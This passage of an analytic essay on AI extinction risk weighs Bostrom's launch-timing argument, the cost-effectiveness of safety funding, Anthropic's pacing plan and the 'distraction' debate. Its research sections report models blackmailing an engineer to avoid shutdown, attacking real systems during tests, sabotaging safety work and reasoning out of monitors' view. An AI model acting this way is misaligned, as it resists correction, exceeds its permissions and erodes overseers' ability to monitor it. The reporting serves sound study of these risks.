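The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it ignores future generations and reduces living people's interests almost entirely to the length and quality of their lives. Many people also want their descendants to exist and humanity to continue. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse, or even a 1% chance, for the prospect of living to 1,000.

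Bostrom's paper discusses concern for other people, but only for those already alive. He argues that old people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake may be roughly balanced by young people who want faster progress for their grandparents' sake. When other readers raised the same problem, he agreed that people have preferences his calculation doesn't capture, and said a desire for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. It is reasonable to study the two separately, but working out what living people would choose requires both analyses.

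Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses surgery for themselves, whereas a company that launches superintelligence chooses for everybody. Häggström thinks the company should first get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told another critic that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs and still make the final decision, and that whoever decides about AI can use one too. This defends doing the analysis, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection to launching without consent. The problem is worse because people's interests differ. By Bostrom's own account, the old and the seriously ill should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

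Another reader pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, only to show when a launch would raise life expectancy. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The first reply is fair, but the problem remains in his later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in his simple timing model is still when the risk has fallen to 32%.

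Critics also worry about how people will use the paper. Häggström complains that Bostrom can disown its conclusions by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He later said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, though he thinks it may be part of a more complicated view that is right. But he conceded that people might quote the paper without its qualifications. Clark (2026) headlined his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he added that a pause might make sense near the end.

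Even someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions has a strong reason to want more safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% today and extra research makes it fall by 50% a year instead of 10%. In his simple timing model, the best delay would rise from 8 months to 2.6 years, but the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 3%. Average life expectancy would rise by about 150 years. On these assumptions, people who care only about those alive today could oppose a long pause and still consider AI safety research one of their highest priorities.

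## Whether more work would reduce the risk

Bostrom assumes in his timing model that safety research lowers the risk every year, while in Jones's model the best amount to spend is often zero when spending achieves little. As Tomas's choice of pandemics showed, an enormous danger can still be a poor priority if extra work would barely reduce it. So the case for working on AI needs an estimate of what the work would achieve, which is probably the least certain number in the argument.

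### What a saved life would cost

Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. About eight billion people are alive, so the spending saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the spending lowers the chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each.

GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do per dollar, provides a benchmark. According to its *Our Top Charities*, the money it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation for mosquito nets from 2022 to 2024 saved one life for every $5,500 or so, on average.

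| Fall in extinction risk from $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.0023 percentage points | About 180,000 | $5,500, the same as nets |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The third row is Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion spent on AI safety would achieve. On that guess, spending the money on bed nets would do more than twice as much good if only people alive today count, so Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety depends on counting future generations.

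The comparison slightly favours AI safety, because malaria mostly kills small children, who lose more years of life than the average person would in an extinction. Some donors may also be able to save a life for less than $5,500. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a 2025 forum post, quotes Gates as saying that he normally saves lives for $2,000 or $3,000 and now does it for less. On the other hand, nobody could quickly spend a billion dollars on nets at the current price. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* implies that it directed about $430 million that year across all its programmes. The biggest difference is that many good studies have measured what nets do, while no study could measure a fall in extinction risk.

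The estimate for AI is a product of several guesses. In an invented example, AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction. The $1 billion has a 2% chance of producing a safety method that works on dangerous systems and that nobody would otherwise have found in time. The leading companies have a 50% chance of using that method, which would remove a fifth of the risk. Multiplying these numbers gives a reduction in extinction risk of 0.01 percentage points. Someone whose last three numbers were each a little over a fifth as large would get 0.0001 percentage points. Two people can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about the result without disagreeing wildly about any one step.

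More evidence could narrow the range of estimates of how far extra work would reduce the risk. Researchers can test whether a safety method keeps working in unfamiliar situations and on stronger models. They can also check whether rival companies adopt it, and whether those companies would have developed it anyway.

### Whether the field is still neglected

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, last updated in January 2026, puts funding for AI safety at $150 million to $400 million a year. The number of AI safety workers grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. If returns diminish logarithmically, one more person now achieves a little over a third of what they would have in 2022.

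That is a real loss, but the field is still small. GiveWell alone directed more money in 2025 than the top of that range. A donor who spread $1 billion over ten years would raise the field's yearly funding by between a quarter and two-thirds. If the risk of extinction is 5% and doubling the field removes only 0.1% of that risk, as Tomas pessimistically assumed, each life saved would cost between about $3,400 and $7,800, roughly the same as saving a life with bed nets. If doubling the field removes 10% of the risk, as Ines assumed, each life would cost less than $80. Tomas might still prefer to fund work on pandemics, but he can't dismiss AI safety as a waste of money compared with ordinary charity.

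People in the field also differ greatly in what they can contribute, which the headcount doesn't show. In late November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving over 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). That one company's decision added about a tenth of the 2025 headcount. These staff can work directly on the most capable models, which most outsiders can't. An outside researcher may add far more by studying how to stop executives from misusing their own models than by tackling a problem that companies have commercial reasons to solve.

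Small projects can still struggle to get funding. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 guide for applicants, warns of delays at a fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. But it lists a training organisation that began making grants only this year.

### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

The best evidence that alignment work can succeed comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers put AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training would stop this.

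Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

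The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a human faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI itself was never tempted in these conversations, this worked as well as the best direct training, with about 1/28 as much data. The model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate was 19%.

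In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

All this counts against the view that the only known way to improve a model's behaviour is to penalise each fault as it appears. But seven months later, the team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

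The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on examples resembling the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Some training methods carry over well to new situations, but developers can't yet reliably predict which ones will.

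The hacking incidents of summer 2026 support the gloomier account. Anthropic had used the broader methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 still attacked a real company during a test. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already reported the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness, so knowing about these faults hadn't been enough to fix them. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations, and that they lacked systematic evidence about larger models.

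Some tools are also becoming less effective. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. Anthropic's interpretability team has responded by shifting from seeking a complete explanation of neural networks towards building tools that can help within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It is discouraging that two leading teams gave up on the more ambitious goal, although they expect their new work to be more useful.

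AI systems may do much of the research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the humans' ideas didn't help. Computing power may soon matter more than additional researchers for faults that a benchmark can measure, but there is no such benchmark for the danger that worries people most, an AI that behaves well until it can take over.

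### Why progress can raise or lower the priority

Good news about alignment can strengthen the case for working on it, although people often take it as a reason to work on something else. The news lowers the risk, but it may also show that work on the problem is effective. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks that doubling the field would remove 1% of that risk. After reading about a promising method, they lower their estimate of the risk to 4% and raise their estimate of the share removed to 5%. The value of doubling the field rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, even though the risk has more than halved.

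Extra work achieves most if alignment turns out to be moderately hard. If it is easy, companies will manage it anyway while making products that people want to buy. If it is practically impossible, only stopping AI development would help. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and would probably trust the considered values of one of them over those of an average human, but he is still very worried about future models. These views are consistent if today's successes come from the easy part of the problem.

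### Amodei's plan to slow down

A safety method protects people only if companies use it and have time to apply it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) in September that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five parts:

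- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
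- Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Anthropic has started with weaker measures of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

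The waiting period would matter most when progress was fastest. If a company built one generation of models a year, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a sixth. If AI systems cut the cycle to three months, the same wait would lengthen it by two-thirds. Nobody has shown how much risk the wait would remove, and it would remove very little if companies spent the time preparing their next capabilities experiments.

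Policy could still be an unusually cheap way to reduce the risk, because one law binds every company it covers. Suppose a law would lower extinction risk by half a percentage point, and $10 million of advocacy would make it a tenth of a percentage point more likely to pass. The advocacy would save 40,000 lives in expectation, at $250 each. Both percentage-point figures are invented, and bad advocacy could make the law less likely to pass.

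Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Democrats could pass a bill after they take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

Others object to who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an uncontrolled race for market share is dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that is winning. Some critics go further and call the plan regulatory capture. Karpf was responding to the September essay, and the November plan partly addresses his objection because it would let the government block a company's training runs. The plan would be stronger if people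 with no stake in the result wrote the thresholds.

China is a harder problem because Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose their lead if they delayed for long. He wants to keep export controls and also negotiate with China, and he thinks a full pause is neither possible nor desirable. Someone who believes that alignment can't succeed at anything like the current pace of AI development would find his plan much too weak.

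### Whether concern has made the danger worse

Some critics think that people worried about AI have increased the risk. OpenAI's founders presented it in 2015 as a safer alternative to profit-driven development. Amodei and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic, also for safety reasons. There are now at least two more leading AI companies than there might have been, and each gives the others a reason to hurry.

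Safety research can also speed up AI development and adoption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as alignment research and helped make ChatGPT useful to the public. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why* could have a similar effect, because businesses will give more work to an AI system they trust not to blackmail them.

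Even a small acceleration of AI could cancel the benefits of work to reduce the risk. Suppose that an extra year to prepare would lower extinction risk by half a percentage point. A $1 billion programme that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would then do more harm than good if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about a week. If an extra year would make little difference to the risk, acceleration matters much less.

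On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic pitched self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

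The list of names is less informative than it looks because the people on it disagree about the risk. It includes Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, Steven Pinker, who has mocked such fears, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic has too much power without agreeing that it has made extinction more likely. The charge about pausing is more important here, because if a company can drop a safety commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, outsiders have little reason to expect much from its next commitment.

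Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it sets off a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

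The mechanism is plausible, since companies do compete fiercely for researchers. But the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with a great deal to gain, and it doesn't show how much faster rivals have moved because of Anthropic. The delays he announced twelve days after the statement are better evidence of good faith, because they slow the company down when competitors are only months away. But he describes the delays as experiments, and Anthropic could end them as it ended its earlier commitments.

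The backfire argument is mostly about starting and strengthening AI companies, so it is a weak reason to avoid all work on the risk, but it should affect which job Ines takes. If she helped Anthropic build more capable models in the hope of influencing it from inside, the good she did through that influence would have to outweigh the harm of leaving everyone else less time to prepare. She would have much less harm to offset if she tested models for an independent evaluator.

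## Present harms, industry interests and the charge of distraction

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing towards a danger the company warns about. Other critics object to the warnings themselves, because they think talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Some suspect that AI companies encourage such talk because it serves their interests.

### The Distraction Argument

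In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would draw attention and money away from the problems of surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers, as well as from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They reason that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. They don't think a rogue superintelligence belongs beside nuclear war on a short list of priorities, but they don't want research on existential risk to stop.

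Swoboda and colleagues, who also reconstructed the arguments about human frailty and checkpoints, formalise a version that depends less on limited attention and more on who shapes the debate:

1. Talk about existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on AI that doesn't exist yet.
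2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with those harms.

They drew these steps from several critics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies, and she questions the credibility of those who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

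Talk of existential risk does harm by distracting people only if their attention was doing more good where it was before. Richards and colleagues supply this premise by calling extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but someone who puts the chance at 5% won't accept that. The Distraction Argument therefore works only for people who already think the risk is small.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

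The argument has divided two research fields. AI ethics mostly studies harms from present systems, such as bias and invasions of privacy, while AI safety mostly studies how people could lose control of more capable ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing, but later said that the communities "despise each other".

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He says he belongs mainly to the safety side. The imbalance is weak evidence about who is right, because if warnings about extinction really were crowding out other work, the people losing attention would complain more.

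Some ethicists also distrust safety researchers because of where their ideas come from. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both AI safety and the movement to accelerate AI to the same group of futurist philosophies. Torres expects safety researchers who now want to slow down to join the race once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström rejects most of this, but concedes that the description fits the heads of the leading laboratories, who sign warnings and race ahead anyway.

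He also speculates about why ethicists dismiss existential risk. Years of jokes about *The Terminator* may have convinced them that the subject is silly, or they may struggle to fit a danger that would kill everyone equally into a politics concerned with privilege. These suggestions may be true of some people, but like attacks on executives' motives, they don't settle whether the ethicists are right.

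### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about other harms. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

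The extinction headlines changed average ratings as follows:

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

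Of these results, only the two for existential harm and the rise of 0.18 for immediate harms remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. The fall of 0.42 is the only result in the table that points towards distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

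The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A newspaper's front page has limited space, so giving more of it to extinction leaves less for other dangers. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. This claim is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

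### Whether attention and money moved

Whether warnings about extinction take attention from present harms depends on whether they increase the total attention AI gets. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 10 of them about extinction. If extinction articles rise to 30 and the total stays at 100, articles about other harms fall from 90 to 70. If the total rises to 140, articles about other harms rise to 110.

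According to Häggström, AI ethics seems to have gained a good deal of attention and resources after the open letters of spring 2023. In an experiment by Friedrich, people became more supportive of work on ethical problems after reading about AI safety. Swoboda and colleagues add that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms rose or held steady. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

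None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in all AI topics, and ethics organisations might have gained even more if extinction had stayed out of the news. Foundations also take months to approve grants, so some of the money may have been decided on before the letters appeared.

Search data and grants also don't measure how legislators spend their time, and Richards and colleagues' argument is most plausible there. Swoboda and colleagues answer that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. These examples show that politicians hadn't forgotten present harms. But even a vetoed bill takes hearings and staff time, and nobody knows what the legislature would have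 done instead. A better test would compare hearings, bills and staff hours before and after the warnings spread, preferably in several legislatures.

The evidence also predates autumn 2026, when extinction dominated the debate. That debate may have pushed other AI problems off the agenda, and it had still not led to new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

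People who want action on extinction risk may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk haven't produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Whether the warnings sell AI

Critics have long suspected that warnings about AI destroying the world are a form of advertising, because they make the product sound powerful. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that the September alarm came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares. Benthall supports regulating AI and admits that he may benefit from the fear himself. The timing is suspicious, but he also acknowledges that many of the companies' founders held these beliefs long before they had shares to sell.

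In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has presented its leaders as geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. This is a fair criticism of the coverage, since being good at training models doesn't make someone good at forecasting what they will do to civilisation. But Ball also mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which don't fit well with the idea that the industry imposed the story on everyone else.

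Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls the companies' behaviour "doom trolling". In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he says the warnings may make a company seem more important, attract engineers who share its fears, or encourage rules that hold back competitors. His best example is Anthropic's Mythos model. By his account, the company persuaded the White House and reporters that Mythos was too dangerous to release, then released it about six weeks later with fairly ordinary safeguards. Newport thinks Mythos was not much better than earlier models at finding weaknesses in software. However, the danger wasn't just marketing, because Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems during one of Anthropic's tests.

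Newport himself doesn't think marketing is the main explanation. He says talk of machines replacing humanity is normal in Silicon Valley, where he considers it almost a religion. After the September resignation, he wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the companies were acting "outside market interest". He thinks they could stop developing their most dangerous agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he allowed that pressure to impress investors might have contributed to OpenAI's reckless hacking tests, but put more weight on ideology. If he is right, the companies believe their own warnings, which makes the advertising charge much weaker.

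The warnings have also hurt AI companies politically. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability for lawmakers and the White House. The companies may still have meant the warnings as advertising and misjudged their effect.

### Whether the warnings keep rivals out

Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write rules that benefit them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of this for over a year. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him calling the company's approach "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Anthropic's Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory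 capture"*.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That reply doesn't address part of his point, because an industry can thrive while its small companies fail. When Amodei published his November plan, Sacks said that big laboratories could absorb its fixed costs but that it wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, a hypothetical audit bill of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but half if it were $40 million.

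Whether Sacks is right about Amodei's plan depends mostly on which companies would have to pay to comply. Amodei proposed rules for companies at or near the frontier, so they should not apply to a business that adapts a small model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards, so legislators may later extend the rules. Even a narrow law could protect the leaders from companies trying to catch up. However, the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which suggests that the company is not only seeking an advantage.

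Sacks's objection is a good reason to exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, but it gives no reason to think frontier models are safe.

### What a speaker's motive can tell us

Many people who warn about AI have little to gain from its sale. The academics and civil society groups who signed the 2023 statement mostly weren't running AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. Sacks also told CBS News that the concern was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is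 safe*).

Resigning doesn't make somebody right, and a former employee may still want attention or own shares. But if every warning were a sales technique, it would be hard to explain why people quit their jobs to give one. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that companies in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the risks of their products.

AI companies have interests on both sides of this dispute. A vice-president at Google co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, and Nick Clegg made a similar case for concentrating on present problems when he was a senior executive at Meta. A company that wants to avoid limits on its most advanced models could use the Distraction Argument, and one that wants favourable rules could exaggerate the danger.

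A commercial motive is a reason to give someone's word less weight. If Amodei would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, his warning is very weak evidence that it is. But a commercial motive doesn't make the danger less real or weaken evidence that other people can check. METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, is equally informative whatever AI executives' motives are.

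### Where the two concerns agree and conflict

Some measures should appeal to both camps. Richards and colleagues accept that research on giving AI systems a sense of ethics, and on detecting manipulation, would help now as well as later. They also think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Someone who fears an AI takeover would want companies to stop racing to build agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision, and Newport wants this too, despite not believing that current methods can lead to superintelligence.

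Making companies legally responsible for what their models do would also help both, though not equally. It would give a company a reason to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide and its agents from breaking into other people's systems. But the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against risking human extinction, because no one would survive to bring one.

Other choices address one concern but neglect or worsen the other. Restricting the release of models that anyone can download may keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but Richards and colleagues warn that it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may reduce discrimination, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a takeover. A law that covers only the largest models won't help someone unfairly rejected by a small hiring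 program, and Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto.

Two compatible measures may still need the same people. A regulator with 20 inspectors has to decide how many will check hiring software and how many will test frontier models. If testing frontier models is worth doing only with at least 15 inspectors, the regulator can't make that decision just by calling both problems important. It has to judge how likely a catastrophe is and how much those 15 inspectors could do to prevent it.

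## How far a piece of evidence should move an estimate

A regulator who has estimated the probability of catastrophe has to revise it when a model breaks into another company's computer systems or passes a difficult safety test. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the size of the revision. The rule is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 5% equals odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

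new odds = old odds × (chance of this observation if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger isn't real)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers catch an AI model sabotaging its own safety tests, and this is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone who started at 5% multiplies odds of 1 to 19 by three, gets 3 to 19, and ends up at about 14%. Someone who started at 0.1% ends up at about 0.3%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 5 percentage points to about 13. For the second person to reach 14%, the likelihood ratio would have to be nearly 160.

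A sceptic who barely reacts to the attack on Hugging Face may still have taken it into account. An event can also be terrible without being evidence of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's dataset *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic under the alias Eve puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks will rely on AI and a security breach will kill or injure at least 100 people. If both happened, she would stay at 3%. This is consistent if she thinks such attacks are equally likely whether or not AI eventually kills everyone.

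Periods without a disaster are usually weak evidence too, as surviving until 2100 would be, but the evidence accumulates. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an Astral Codex Ten post, compares the theory that each new kind of weapon sent to Ukraine has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike with the theory that there is no chance. Someone who starts by giving each theory 50% and sees three new weapons arrive without a strike should still give the dangerous theory 48.5%. If the same two theories applied to new AI models, about 54 harmless releases would bring the dangerous one down to 25%.

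### Today's estimate and the average of tomorrow's

If catching a model at sabotage would raise an estimate, failing to catch one has to lower it. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of catching one by 2030 if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance the danger is real should then expect an 11% chance of a catch. Their estimate would rise to 13.6% if researchers caught one and fall to 3.9% if they didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new estimates average 5%, the same as the original estimate.

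For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is, equals their estimate today. If the average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's estimate. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that a high chance of a small move in one direction must therefore be balanced by a low chance of a large move in the other.

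This gives a way to check a crux, a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues studied worried and sceptical forecasters in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their report on the study, uses two invented people to show how informative a good crux was. Each person thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to their own crux will be yes.

| | Chance | Worried person, now at 25% | Sceptic, now at 1% |
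|---|---|---|---|
| Their crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| It doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | | 25.0% | 1.0% |

The worried person has a 20% chance of moving to 6.2% and an 80% chance of moving to 29.7%, which average out to their starting estimate of 25% (1.24 + 23.76). Their crux would be good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment, while the sceptic's would be bad news. Even with a crux this informative, the worried person will most likely end up less than five points from where they began.

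### Carlsmith's case for worrying early

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith applied the averaging rule to his own fears. He had noticed people becoming much more worried when a model such as GPT-4 came out, and thought this made sense only if the model or something else had surprised them. If you expect AI to keep improving, and expect that seeing the improved systems will alarm you more, you should be more alarmed now.

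His example used GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Your estimate today should be 80% × 50% + 20% × 10%, or 42%. But while GPT-6 is still an abstraction, you might guess that you would put the chance of doom at only 20% if it were scary smart, which gives 18% overall. You would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 if doom comes for $30 if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, because you expect the ticket to be worth only $20 in that case. When the model arrives and frightens you, you value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it for $30.

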